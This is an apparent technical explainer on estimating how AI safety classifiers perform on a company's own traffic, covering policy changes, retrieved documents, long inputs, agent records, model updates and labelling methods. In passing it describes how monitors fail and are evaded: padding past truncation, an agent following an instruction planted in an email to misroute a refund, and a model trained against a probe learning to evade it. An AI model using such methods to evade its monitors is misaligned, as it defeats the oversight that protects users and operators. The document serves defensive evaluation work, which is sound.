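These gains are on policies the classifiers hadn't seen, but an unseen policy can still resemble the training policies. In PolicyShiftBench, the held-out policies use the same seven risk categories and the same kinds of facts as the training policies. For example, the held-out medical policy allows nudity in medical images, an exception that one of the training policies also has. Even so, PolicyShiftGuard-7B's accuracy fell from 86.3% on the familiar policies to 69.9% on the held-out ones. Gemini, which had no special training for the test, got 78.3% on the held-out policies, although its paired score was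 lower.

DynaBench's test rules are new, but the same team wrote the training and test rules, and both cover conversations with business chatbots. Feng and colleagues measured DynaGuard-8B's accuracy at 80.1% on DynaBench and 64.1% on their agent records. Its false positive rate, calculated from the published precision and recall, was 9% on DynaBench and 45% on the agent records. The content also changed, from chatbot conversations to agent records, so the new rules may not be the main cause of the drop in accuracy.

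A company can reasonably prefer a classifier trained on varied policies, but the classifier's score on someone else's held-out rules may not apply to the company's own rules, such as one about refunds.

### What a company can keep after relabelling

How much of the developer's test is reusable depends on whether the classifier reads the new rule and whether the test contains relevant examples.

| Change | Can be kept | Must be redone |
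| --- | --- | --- |
| New labelling rule, same classifier prompt | Test items, verdicts and scores | Labels and every accuracy metric |
| New labelling rule, also placed in the prompt | Test items | Labels, verdicts and every accuracy metric |
| New rule about content missing from the test | Results for rules that haven't changed, if their prompts are the same | New items, labels and verdicts for the new rule |

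The first row applies to a fixed-list classifier such as Qwen3Guard if the developer publishes the classifier's verdict on every test item. Cost, speed and the share of test items flagged don't depend on the labels, so they carry over. The second row applies to most policy-conditioned classifiers, because the company will put its own rule in the prompt.

Relabelling can be quicker if one rule is strictly narrower than the other. A company that just removes offences from the developer's rule has to recheck only the items labelled as violations, because everything else is still harmless, while a company that just adds offences has to recheck only the items labelled harmless.

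Relabelled items can still give too favourable a result. The developer probably chose difficult examples near its own boundary, such as insults that may or may not count as harassment. Under a rule about threats, most of those insults are easy to classify as harmless, and the test may contain very few messages that are almost threats. The company would need to write or collect more of these messages, and a rule against promising refunds would probably need an entirely new set of examples.

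## What happens when the classifier is placed in a different pipeline?

In the developer's test, the classifier read one short message at a time. In the support assistant, other software assembles the classifier's input. It may paste help articles next to the customer's question, include earlier turns of the conversation, log the assistant's calls to the refund system, and cut whatever doesn't fit. The supplier of the assistant's language model will also update the model from time to time. The classifier's input is part of its configuration, so most of these changes put an S on C in the selection diagram, and the transport formula can't correct for those.

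### Retrieved documents

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the user's prompt. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding harmless documents changes a classifier's verdict. The classifiers were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and two general models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, given the Llama Guard prompt. For the input check, each classifier judged 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five Wikipedia passages found by keyword search for each request. For the output check, eight chat models answered the requests, and the classifiers judged each answer with and without the passages in the user's prompt.

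The documents flipped 10.9% of input verdicts and 8.4% of output verdicts on average. About 72% of the input flips went from right to wrong, which for a harmful request means from "unsafe" to "safe". The miss rate rose by about 7 points. Llama Guard 4 did worst, flipping 24% of its input verdicts, about 90% of them from right to wrong, so its recall must have fallen by about 19 points. Some flips may be noise, like those Demirkiran and Ernstberger got by changing only the spacing, but noise alone is unlikely to turn so many more verdicts wrong than right.

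On 1,569 harmless requests that sound alarming, the documents flipped about 14% of input verdicts, and two-thirds of those flips removed a false alarm. The documents therefore pushed input verdicts towards "safe" whether or not the request was harmful, much as a higher threshold would. Lowering the threshold could correct that shift, but not any drop in AUC.

The documents did not clearly push the output check toward either "safe" or "unsafe". Of 200 flipped output verdicts inspected by hand, 46.5% went from safe to unsafe. Of the same 200, 63.5% were changes for the worse, so the documents probably caused both new false alarms and new misses.

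A single document was enough to cause most of the flips, and She et al. conclude that the amount of text isn't the main cause. But the amount did affect the direction of the flips. With one document, 55% of Llama Guard 4's input flips on harmful requests went from correct to wrong, so the gains and losses in recall nearly cancelled out. With ten documents, 95% went from correct to wrong. An operator who tracked only the flip rate would miss most of that loss of recall.

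Neither of the remedies tested worked well. Telling the classifiers to ignore retrieved text lowered most flip rates but raised the share of harmful flips for four of the five input checks. High reasoning effort cut gpt-oss-120b's flip rate by only about 0.5 points on inputs and 1.5 on outputs. A simpler option for the support assistant is to run the input check before the software adds any documents, which keeps the input in the form the developer tested. The company would then need a separate check for attacks hidden in the documents.

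### Long conversations and truncation

Retrieved passages are short compared with a long conversation or a pasted file. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, placed short harmful texts inside harmless Wikipedia text and increased the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. Average recall fell from 76% to 25%, while the false positive rate rose by only about 1 point. These are some of the recall figures:

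| Classifier | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B, strict mode) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% |

WildGuard is slightly ahead of gpt-oss-safeguard on the shortest inputs but 68 points behind at 4,096 words, so a ranking on short prompts can't be relied on for long ones. Part of WildGuard's decline is due to formatting, because about 40% of its replies at the greatest length were unreadable and the researchers counted those as errors.

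Length itself explains only some of the loss. When Chen and colleagues lengthened the input by repeating the harmful text, recall fell only from 85% to 68%. The larger problem is dilution, where the harmful text becomes a small share of the input. Recall also fell with more realistic filler. When ordinary chatbot conversations surrounded the harmful text, average recall for six classifiers was 68.7% at 256 words, 44.0% at about 2,000 words (a length support conversations can easily reach) and 27.3% at the greatest length.

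The position of the harmful part matters too. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tested this as part of their work on LLaDA-Guard, a classifier that asks which label better explains the text. Its score is

log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

and it flags the text if the score is above zero. The researchers moved the decisive phrase to the beginning, middle or end of an input and added more and more harmless filler. For several ordinary classifiers, which read from left to right and then write a verdict, F1 dropped sharply when the phrase came early in a long input. LLaDA-Guard stayed close to its best F1 in every position. The published curves show F1 relative to each classifier's own peak, so a flat curve doesn't mean that the classifier is accurate. Still, a threat in a customer's first message, followed by twenty turns about delivery dates, would be in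 the worst place for many classifiers.

If the software truncates long inputs, it may remove the threat before the classifier runs. Cutting the start removes earlier turns, and cutting the end removes the newest message. *HaloGuard 1.0* points out that an attacker can add padding to push a request past the cut. HaloGuard avoids this by processing the whole input in overlapping windows. With windows of 4,096 tokens that advance by 2,048, an input of 10,000 tokens takes about four passes.

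Chen and colleagues tried a similar remedy, splitting the input into segments of 64 to 512 words and flagging the whole input if the classifier flagged any segment. They chose the segment length for each classifier and input length, and left some inputs whole. Scores on five tests rose by an average of 22 points. This may work because the segments are roughly the length that developers test. But false alarms accumulate over segments as they do over policies. An input of 32,768 words has 64 segments of 512 words. If each had an independent 3% chance of a false alarm, the classifier would flag 86% of harmless inputs of that length. The real figure is probably much lower, since F1 also rose on tests that include harmless inputs. Splitting can also cause the classifier to miss a harmful request whose parts look harmless separately.

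### Response verdicts that depend on the prompt

An output check usually reads the user's prompt along with the response, because a reply such as "yes, twice a day" means little without the question. The verdict should still be about the response. Lek and colleagues took 250 safe responses, attached each one to a safe prompt and then to an unsafe prompt, and asked the classifiers to judge only the response. The share of responses labelled unsafe rose by this much when the prompt became unsafe:

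| Classifier | Increase in "unsafe" verdicts (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.4 |
| WildGuard | 30.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.8 |
| Granite Guardian | 14.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 13.2 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 6.0 |
| NemoGuard | 0.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.0 |

NemoGuard and ShieldGemma use separate templates for prompts and responses, and the researchers attribute the near-zero results to this separation. That explanation is plausible, but a classifier that rarely flags responses would also show little change, and two of the three ShieldGemma sizes have F1 scores below 30% on two of the paper's three response datasets.

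A false positive rate for responses therefore depends on the prompts that came with them. If the developer paired harmless responses with harmless prompts, the published rate will be too low for an assistant that receives many harmful prompts. Suppose the support assistant refuses 500 abusive requests a day and the output check wrongly flags 40% of the refusals. Blocking a refusal does little harm, but the log would list 200 refusals a day as unsafe responses, and the company might conclude that its model is much less safe than it is.

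### Tool calls and agent records

A typical chat classifier's template has one field for the user's message and one for the response. An agent's record also contains the commands it ran, their arguments and the results. If the template has no field for these, the developer has no recall figure for them to use as the source recall in the transport formula.

An operator can work around the template by leaving out the tool calls, but this makes some violations impossible to detect. Suppose a customer asks for a refund, and the agent follows an instruction planted in an email and sends the money to a stranger's card. It then replies, "Your refund is on its way." Without the tool call, this record can be identical to that of an honest refund. The classifier gives identical inputs the same result, so its recall on these thefts would equal its false positive rate on honest refunds, perhaps 3%.

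The operator could instead paste the tool calls into one of the existing fields. That is a new configuration, and the results can be very poor. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, compared classifiers on ATBench, which consists of agent records, on PolicyGuardBench, which pairs agent records with written policies, and on DynaBench's chatbot conversations with custom rules. These are F1 scores:

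| Classifier | Agent records | Agent records with a policy | Conversations with a policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 9.8% | 4.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 7.3% | 59.5% | 13.2% |
| AgentDoG (4B) | 71.1% | 60.6% | 65.9% |
| PolicyGuard (4B) | 7.1% | 87.6% | 72.0% |
| DynaGuard (4B) | 60.5% | 59.3% | 75.5% |
| UniGuard (0.6B) | 66.4% | 64.8% | 74.9% |

UniGuard is the researchers' own classifier, which they trained from the small Qwen3Guard. On eight ordinary tests of prompts and responses, both average about 78%. On agent records, one scores 10% and the other 66%, so a chat score can't distinguish a classifier that handles agent records from one that doesn't. (Even 66% is only about what flagging everything would score on a test where half the records are unsafe.)

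"Agent records" also covers more than one target setting. PolicyGuard has the best score on agent records with a policy and the worst on ATBench, which also consists of agent records but uses a different log format and no custom policy. Fomin's figures for injections in tool results ranged from 0% to 98.9% depending on the base model, which is another reason to distrust a general claim that a classifier works on agents.

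The DynaBench column is hard to reconcile with earlier results. Feng and colleagues found that two Qwen3Guard models caught about 2% of the violations, which implies an F1 of about 4%. Pham and colleagues report F1 scores of 56.7% for the smallest Qwen3Guard and 70.4% for the 4-billion-parameter version. The two teams may have differed in how they arranged the policy and conversation in the prompt, or in how they treated the "controversial" label, and an operator has to make the same choices.

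To train UniGuard, the researchers rewrote 1,000 safety cases in up to five forms: a prompt, a response, a conversation, a record of one agent and a record of several agents. Training made the model's internal representations of different forms of the same case more similar. Without that step, average F1 on the three benchmarks fell by 20.5 points, which suggests that part of the original failure was due to format. Format isn't the whole explanation, though, because the new agent records also introduced harms that chat data rarely contains, such as acting without approval or giving a tool the wrong arguments.

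Confidence scores also transferred poorly. The researchers chose a confidence cut-off that accepted at least 80% of verdicts on their development data and left the rest for review. For a version of UniGuard trained without their calibration method, the same cut-off accepted only 34% to 42% of verdicts on the three benchmarks. At those rates, a company that had planned to review a fifth of its agent records would have to review 58% to 66% of them.

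### When the assistant's model is updated

Updating the assistant's language model can change a classifier's accuracy even if the classifier stays the same, because a classifier that checks outputs will then read different responses. She et al. found that responses from one model, Gemma 7B, gave the lowest flip rate for Llama Guard 2 and 4 but the highest for gpt-oss-20b.

A probe is more exposed to model updates because it reads the activations of the model being updated. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) simulated such an update. The researchers trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from embeddings, the vectors that a language model uses to represent text. They then added random noise to the embeddings of the test comments without changing the classifier. At a noise level of about 0.02, AUC fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than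 chance. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the wrong classifications had a confidence above 0.8. A company that monitored confidence scores could easily miss the failure.

The noise was much larger than the paper suggests. Sahoo and colleagues describe it as a rotation of about 1°, but their equation adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates. The total length of the noise is then about

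0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6

and the embedding itself has a length of 1, so the noise turns it by about 31°. The researchers also report a collapse when they add one fixed vector to every embedding. That result is puzzling, because adding the same vector to everything should barely change the order of a linear classifier's scores, and AUC depends only on the order.

They acknowledge that their perturbations may not resemble real model updates. Random noise moves each text in its own direction, while an update applies the same new weights to every text, so similar texts will tend to move together. Tsatsos (2026) tested real updates in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. He trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat version and a reasoning model trained on text written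 by DeepSeek-R1.

Training on the DeepSeek text moved the activations for individual prompts about as far as the artificial noise did, by about 16° to 38° when the published cosines are converted to angles. But AUC hardly changed across all eight successors, shifting by between −0.011 and +0.027 on prompts like those in training and between −0.015 and +0.053 on a separate set. The size of the movement is evidently a poor predictor of how much performance will fall, and the simulated collapse shouldn't be used to forecast the effect of an ordinary update.

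The threshold did not carry over as well as AUC. The same probes at the same threshold flagged more of the harmless prompts that sound harmful on the reasoning models (38% to 68%) than on the base models (29% to 42%). So after an update, an operator might be able to keep the probe but would still need to reset its threshold with labelled data.

Tsatsos covers only Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models and one recipe for the reasoning models, and other work suggests two limits on its encouraging results. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes for the authorship of a text moved between base and final models with little loss when they read the text's own tokens. At the last position before the answer, even probes trained on the final model often did worse than those trained on the base model. The position a probe reads may therefore affect whether it still works after an update. The second limit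 applies when developers use a probe's score as a training signal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) finds that a model trained against a fixed probe learns to evade it, and that refitting the probe during training matters most. An operator who doesn't know how a supplier trained the new version can't rule out such evasion without a test.

### Two checks in one system

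Many products run more than one classifier. Suppose the support assistant has two checks, each with 90% recall, and blocks a message if either check flags it. If their errors are independent, both miss a harmful message 1% of the time (10% × 10%), so the system catches 99% of harmful messages. If both checks miss the same messages, the second catches nothing extra and recall stays at 90%. Of 1,000 harmful messages a day, 10 get through in the first case and 100 in the second.

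The company could also require both checks to agree before it blocks anything, which reduces false alarms:

| Rule | Errors | Recall | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block if either flags | Independent | 99% | 5.9% |
| Block if either flags | Fully shared | 90% | 3% |
| Block if both flag | Independent | 81% | 0.09% |
| Block if both flag | Fully shared | 90% | 3% |

If one message in a thousand is harmful, precision is about 47% in the third row, compared with 2.9% for a single check. If the checks share the same errors, precision stays at 2.9%. The published accuracy of each check is the same in every row, so the company can't use it to work out which row describes its pipeline.

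Errors will often be partly shared because some inputs are hard for every classifier. Long inputs are an obvious candidate, given how many classifiers lost recall on them in the tests by Chen and colleagues. Suppose 80% of harmful messages are in short conversations, where each check catches 97.5%, and 20% are in long ones, where each catches 60%. Overall recall is still 90% for each check. Even if the errors are independent within each group, the share that both checks miss is

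0.8 × 0.025² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 3.25%

or about three times the 1% that the overall figures suggest. Other errors may overlap less. When Weng and colleagues reworded policies, for instance, different judges flipped on mostly different items, so a second classifier might help more with errors of that kind.

The same example shows why the second check's published recall is misleading when the checks run one after the other. The first check misses 100 of every 1,000 harmful messages, mostly from long conversations. The second check catches 67.5 of those 100, so its recall on the messages it receives is 67.5%, even though it would catch 90% of the full set. Reynolds warns about this gap when people join separate findings into a chain. To find the recall of the pair, the company has to run both checks on the same harmful messages and count the ones that both miss.

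## How can a deployer estimate accuracy on its own traffic?

The company with the support assistant wants to know how many harmful messages its classifier will miss and how many harmless ones it will flag. It can work towards an answer in this order:

1. Fix the configuration, including the model version, prompts, threshold and the exact text the classifier will read.
2. List the differences between the developer's test and the support assistant, and mark them on a selection diagram.
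3. Check overlap by sorting a few thousand recent messages by input type and looking for types the developer never tested.
4. Correct the developer's figures by formula where the assumptions are plausible.
5. Label a sample of its own traffic.

Labelling comes last because it costs the most and the earlier steps can make it unnecessary. For example, if the corrected false positive rate implies more flags than the reviewers can read, the company needs a different threshold or classifier. Settling the configuration comes first because any later change to it could make the labelled results obsolete.

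### Weighting and outcome models

The transport formula for recall works with a few input types, but biostatisticians have developed more general versions for hospitals that want to use a risk model built elsewhere. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) assumes that researchers have labelled data from the source and unlabelled data from the target. It also requires that the outcome depend on the measured features in the same way in both populations, and that every combination of features found in the target be possible in the source (the overlap condition).

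They call a feature that goes with larger or smaller errors a "prediction error modifier". Suppose message length is one. The developer's 1,000 harmless prompts were 900 short questions, of which the classifier flagged 9, and 100 long complaints, of which it flagged 21, which gives the published 3%. In a sample of 1,000 messages to the support assistant, 400 are short questions and 600 are long complaints. (Nearly all of them are harmless, so the company can ignore the few that aren't.)

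Weighting makes the test look like the target. Each short question in the test gets a weight of 400/900, or 0.44, and each long complaint a weight of 600/100, or 6. The weighted number of false alarms is

9 × 0.44 + 21 × 6 = 130

in 1,000, or 13%. Outcome modelling instead averages each group's error rate over the target's mix, as the transport formula does: 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 21% = 13%.

The two methods agree here because there are only two groups. With many features, weighting requires a model of how likely a message is to come from the target rather than the source, while outcome modelling requires a model of the error rate. A doubly robust estimator uses both models and is accurate in large samples if either is correct. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) develops one for average errors, and *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or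 marker performance* (2024) develops one for AUC.

In a simulation by Steingrimsson and colleagues, a model's mean squared error was 22.5 on the source data and 45.8 on the target data. Weighting the source data recovered the target figure, but this was a best case because the researchers knew the correct form of the weighting model. According to *Semi-supervised Transfer Learning for Evaluation of Model Classification Performance* (2022), weighting can perform poorly when the weights are badly estimated. Even with perfect weights, the 13% figure above has a 95% margin of error of about 5 percentage points, because it is based mostly on 100 long complaints.

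Recall is harder to estimate because the company doesn't know which of its unlabelled messages are harmful. It can use the source data to predict how likely each target message is to be harmful, but this only works if messages with the same features are equally likely to be harmful in both settings. If the developer made half of the test messages harmful, that condition fails for almost any short list of features. For example, a long complaint may have a one in two chance of being a violation in the test but a one in a thousand chance at the support desk.

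The assumption about what stays the same can matter more than the choice of estimator. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) includes code that transports a medical marker under three rival assumptions. Applied to the developer's test at a prevalence of 0.1%, it gives these results:

| What stays the same | Precision in the support assistant |
| --- | --- |
| Precision, and its equivalent for unflagged messages | 96.8% |
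| Recall and the false positive rate | 2.9% |
| Neither, but the odds of the underlying causes all change by one common factor | About 16% |

The developer's table of counts is the same in each row, so the company can't use it to decide which row is right. The first row is implausible for a benchmark whose prevalence the developer chose, but the other two are harder to tell apart without labels from the company's own traffic.

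A deployer can't determine a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled traffic alone. *Beyond reweighting* notes that researchers can measure how far the features have shifted from source to target, but not how far the outcome has shifted given the features. It proposes using past cases to estimate how large the second shift tends to be relative to the first. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* found that reweighting the training data for differences between patients barely improved predictions at other hospitals. The study aimed to improve the models, not to estimate their accuracy, but its result suggests that the hospitals also differed in ways the measured features didn't capture.

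### Why random sampling is inefficient

Labelling a random sample of the company's own traffic avoids these assumptions. At 0.1% prevalence, though, 10,000 labelled messages would contain only about 10 violations. If the classifier caught 8 of them, the 95% confidence interval for recall would run from 49% to 94%. The same sample gives the false positive rate to within about 0.3 percentage points, because almost all the messages are harmless.

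*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) calculates the sample sizes needed to estimate prevalence to within 20% of its true value. About 9,500 labels are enough if 1% of items are violations, but about 96,000 are needed if 0.1% are. The larger sample would contain about 96 violations, enough to measure a recall of 90% to within about 6 percentage points. Labelling that sample at one message a minute would take 1,600 hours.

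### A sample stratified by score

The company can find more violations with the same number of labels by using the classifier's scores. It divides a day's messages into bands by score, labels a random sample from each band, and gives each labelled message a weight equal to the number of messages it represents. Here is a possible result with 10,000 labels:

| Score band | Messages | Labelled | Weight | Violations found | Estimated violations |
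| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, high score | 870 | 290 | 3 | 200 | 600 |
| Flagged, just above the threshold | 30,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 15 | 300 |
| Unflagged, just below the threshold | 40,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| Unflagged, low score | 929,130 | 6,210 | 149.6 | 0 | 0 |

If N is the number of messages in a band, n the number labelled and x the number of violations found, the estimate is

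recall = (sum of N × x/n over the flagged bands) / (sum of N × x/n over all bands)

which is 900/980, or 91.8%. Without the weights it would be 215/219, or 98.2%, because the sample includes a much larger share of the flagged messages than of the unflagged ones.

This sample contains 219 violations, compared with about 10 in a random one, but the lowest band still leaves recall uncertain. Finding no violations among the 6,210 messages labeled in that band gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/6,210 on its violation rate, or 449 violations in the whole band. Recall could then be as low as 900/(980 + 449), or 63%, even if the other estimates were exact. To show that recall is at least 80%, the company would have to label about 19,000 messages from the lowest band and find no violations.

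One violation found in that band would add 150 estimated violations and reduce the recall estimate to about 80%. *Agile Modeling* (2023), which describes a system for building image classifiers, reports the same difficulty. The weights for very large low-score bands become extreme, and its researchers left them out. Unweighted results may be acceptable for comparing classifiers on the same images, but they don't estimate recall on live traffic. The company also shouldn't skip the low band, because it contains the classifier's most confident misses.

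Wei and colleagues give the allocation that minimises the variance of a prevalence estimate. Each band's share of the labels is proportional to

N × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of violations in the band. Nobody knows p in advance, so they label a small pilot sample in each band first. They also add one imaginary violation and one imaginary harmless item to each pilot, so that a band with no violations in its pilot still gets labels. For recall, the unflagged side usually needs more. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, studied the equivalent problem in legal document searches and found that spending about 20% of labels on retrieved documents and 80% on the rest worked reasonably well. The example above splits them 18 to 82.

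Wei and colleagues estimated that stratifying would cut the number of labels needed by 15% to 42% on six Reddit forums, where personal attacks made up 1.5% to 7% of visible comments. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports that stratifying reduced the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014 on a central bank's records of conversations with firms, most of which weren't about wages.

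*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) also varies the chance of selection within each band, so that messages with suspicious scores are more likely to be labelled. Each labelled item is then weighted in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. On a private dataset where the classifier was wrong 0.44% of the time, 500 labels chosen this way were about 6.3 times as efficient as 500 random ones. The advantage can disappear when the scores are poorly chosen. On a breast cancer dataset, sampling by score without bands did slightly worse than random sampling.

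The method estimates the overall error rate, which is the wrong quantity to estimate for the support assistant. The classifier makes 30,070 errors a day there, of which 29,970 are false alarms and 100 are misses, so even a very precise estimate of the total would give almost no information about the misses.

Small samples also tend to make recall look too high. In one of Webber's examples, true recall is 25% and reviewers label 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents, but the average estimate is 31%. About one sample in 20 includes none of the relevant documents that the search missed, so the estimate is 100%. Webber points out that this gives people who evaluate their own search a reason to keep the sample small. In simulated legal searches, 95% intervals from the usual formula, which assumes a bell curve, contained the true recall only 86% of the time. Webber recommends a method based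 on beta-binomial distributions, whose intervals contained it 95% of the time.

These calculations treat the labels as correct. If reviewers wrongly marked 0.5% of the 6,210 low-scoring messages as violations, they would report 31 false misses, which weighting would scale up to more than 4,600. The company should therefore recheck every apparent violation in the low band. Reviewers can also overlook real violations, so the company should have experts independently label some messages. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes a "golden set" of expert labels that Pinterest uses to check other labellers.

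### Reviewing only flagged messages

Many companies already have people who review flagged messages. Their decisions are enough to estimate precision, which is the share of flagged messages that are violations. They can't be used to estimate recall, because nobody has looked for violations among the other 969,130 messages. If the company treated all of those as harmless, its estimated recall would be 100% no matter how many violations the classifier missed.

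Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors usually recommend a prostate biopsy only when a blood test result is above some level, so they don't know how many men below that level have cancer. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that checking only positive cases makes a test's sensitivity look too high and its specificity too low.

If doctors check some of the negative cases, statisticians can scale the results up to all of them, much as the weights do in the stratified sample. The simulation study *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* finds that such corrections don't work well when there are few false negatives, as with the support assistant. User complaints aren't a reliable way to estimate missed violations either, because people report some kinds of violation more readily than others, and a person who sends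 a threat won't report it.

The company also has to keep the messages it blocks. Wei and colleagues lacked full records of removed Reddit comments, so they could calculate only an upper bound on recall, which assumed that every removal was correct. Their bound of 83.6% for a legal advice forum may be far above the true recall, because moderators there also removed many off-topic comments.

### Prevalence from the flag rate

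Solving the earlier flag-rate equation for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

The formula works reasonably well when violations are common. Suppose 10% of messages on a forum are violations, recall is 90%, and the company believes the false positive rate is 3% when it is really 2.9%. The classifier then flags 11.61% of messages, and the formula estimates that 9.9% are violations. In the earlier support assistant example, the same small error pushed the estimate below zero because false alarms make up nearly all the flags.

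The formula also assumes that recall and the false positive rate have not changed since the company measured them. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, compare this assumption with the main alternative, that a message with a given score is as likely to be a violation as before. The formula's assumption suits cases where people start with an intention, such as to threaten someone, and then write the message. When readers instead judge a message by its features, the alternative is more suitable, provided the messages that receive each score stay similar.

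Wu and Resnick simulated both situations, with a strong and a weak classifier:

| Simulated data | True prevalence | Estimate if score distributions for each class are stable | Estimate if the meaning of a score is stable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intention first, strong classifier | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Intention first, weak classifier | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Features first, strong classifier | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
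| Features first, weak classifier | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

The wrong assumption causes much less error in the estimate when the classifier is strong. A company could calculate the estimate under each assumption and distrust both if they are far apart. Agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are right, because both assumptions could be wrong.

A labelled sample is safer, but even a large platform may not be able to give an exact figure. Meta says on its *prevalence metric* page that it can estimate only an upper limit for violations that people rarely see.

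### Synthetic inputs

When the company has too few real violations, it can write examples or have a language model write them. These synthetic inputs are good for finding obvious gaps, such as a classifier missing every threat in Spanish, and for checking that an update hasn't broken anything. They can also give a provisional estimate of recall for an input type the developer never tested.

Synthetic threats can't show how common each type of threat is in real traffic. Recall on them may also differ from recall on real threats, since a change of style can matter a lot, as it did for Zhang and Ren's self-harm detector. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) makes the same point about audits that use inputs written by researchers, which measure performance on those inputs and not on production traffic.

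### Model-written labels

A language model can label a million messages much more cheaply than people can, but its mistakes can badly distort the recall estimate when violations are rare. Suppose a judge model correctly labels 95% of violations and 99% of harmless messages, and the company runs it on the 969,130 unflagged messages. It would find 95 of the 100 violations the classifier missed, but would also wrongly label about 9,690 harmless messages as violations. With 900 correct flags, the company would estimate the classifier's recall at about 8%, when it is actually 90%.

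*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting for such errors by having people label a calibration set as well. In this case the correction is

true share of violations = (judge's share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This correction uses the prevalence formula with the judge in place of the classifier, so it is also sensitive to small errors in specificity. If the judge's true specificity is 98.9% but the company uses 99%, the corrected estimate is about 1,130 misses and the estimated recall is 44%. Measuring specificity to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 38,000 human labels on harmless messages, nearly four times as many as the stratified sample used.

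The judge's error rates may also differ between groups of messages. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one calibration set for several models without justification, and notes that a small remaining bias can reverse the result of a close comparison. A judge that resembles the classifier may miss the same messages, which would make recall look better than it is.

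The company can avoid most of these problems by using the judge to choose which messages people label. It could split the low-score band into messages the judge flags as suspicious and the rest, and sample the flagged ones more heavily. As Wei and colleagues point out, a poor model makes such a sample less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because people still assign every label. The rest of the band would still need thousands of labels to rule out a large number of misses.

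*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest measures the share of views that go to violating content each day. A model's scores guide the sampling, a language model labels the sample, and staff check the labeller against expert labels. Because the measure is based on views, a post that many people saw counts for more. A company with few violations per million would need an extremely accurate labeller to do the same.

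### Predicting errors without reading the messages

Some companies can't label live traffic because contracts or privacy rules prevent staff from reading it. For this situation, Microsoft's CorrectGuard method trains a second model to predict whether the classifier's verdict is correct, given the input and the verdict. The training uses only labelled public data.

Faulkner and colleagues tested three classifiers on 13 datasets, each time leaving out the dataset they were testing on. The simplest baseline is to assume that every verdict is correct, which is right as often as the classifier is. This table gives the best results for two versions of the method, one that prompts GPT-5.4 with ten examples and one that sees only a noisy binary fingerprint of the text:

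| Classifier | Assume every verdict is correct | GPT-5.4 with the text | Fingerprint only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Granite Guardian (2B) | 58% | 84.0% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 68% | 78.9% | 67.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 69% | 82.7% | 72.1% |

The gains in the middle column are large, but they may come simply from having GPT-5.4, a much bigger model than any of the classifiers, assess the same text. GPT-5.4 also needs access to the messages, even though no person reads them. The fingerprint offers more privacy, but it improves little on the baseline and does slightly worse than the baseline for Qwen3Guard.

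For the versions that produce a probability, the lowest average calibration error was about 21 percentage points. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to rank verdicts and choose which ones to pass to another check, but not to estimate a classifier's overall accuracy. In the support assistant's traffic, for example, only about one unflagged message in 10,000 is a miss, so a predictor whose probabilities are off by even one percentage point can't estimate the number of misses.

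The ranking is useful, but many verdicts would still need review. With the best predictor for each classifier, the company could accept 38% to 52% of verdicts if it tolerated errors in 15% of those accepted. These figures come from benchmarks where the classifiers were wrong about a third of the time or more, so they would differ on ordinary support messages.

### Changes in user behaviour after launch

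An accuracy estimate made before launch is based on messages from people who haven't yet used the assistant with the classifier running. Once the classifier starts blocking messages, some people will reword them, repeat them or give up. A customer with a harmless but angry complaint may learn to write more politely, which would lower the false positive rate. Others may telephone instead, which removes their messages from the sample. Some people will try to evade the classifier, so recall on their messages may be lower than any pre-launch sample suggests.

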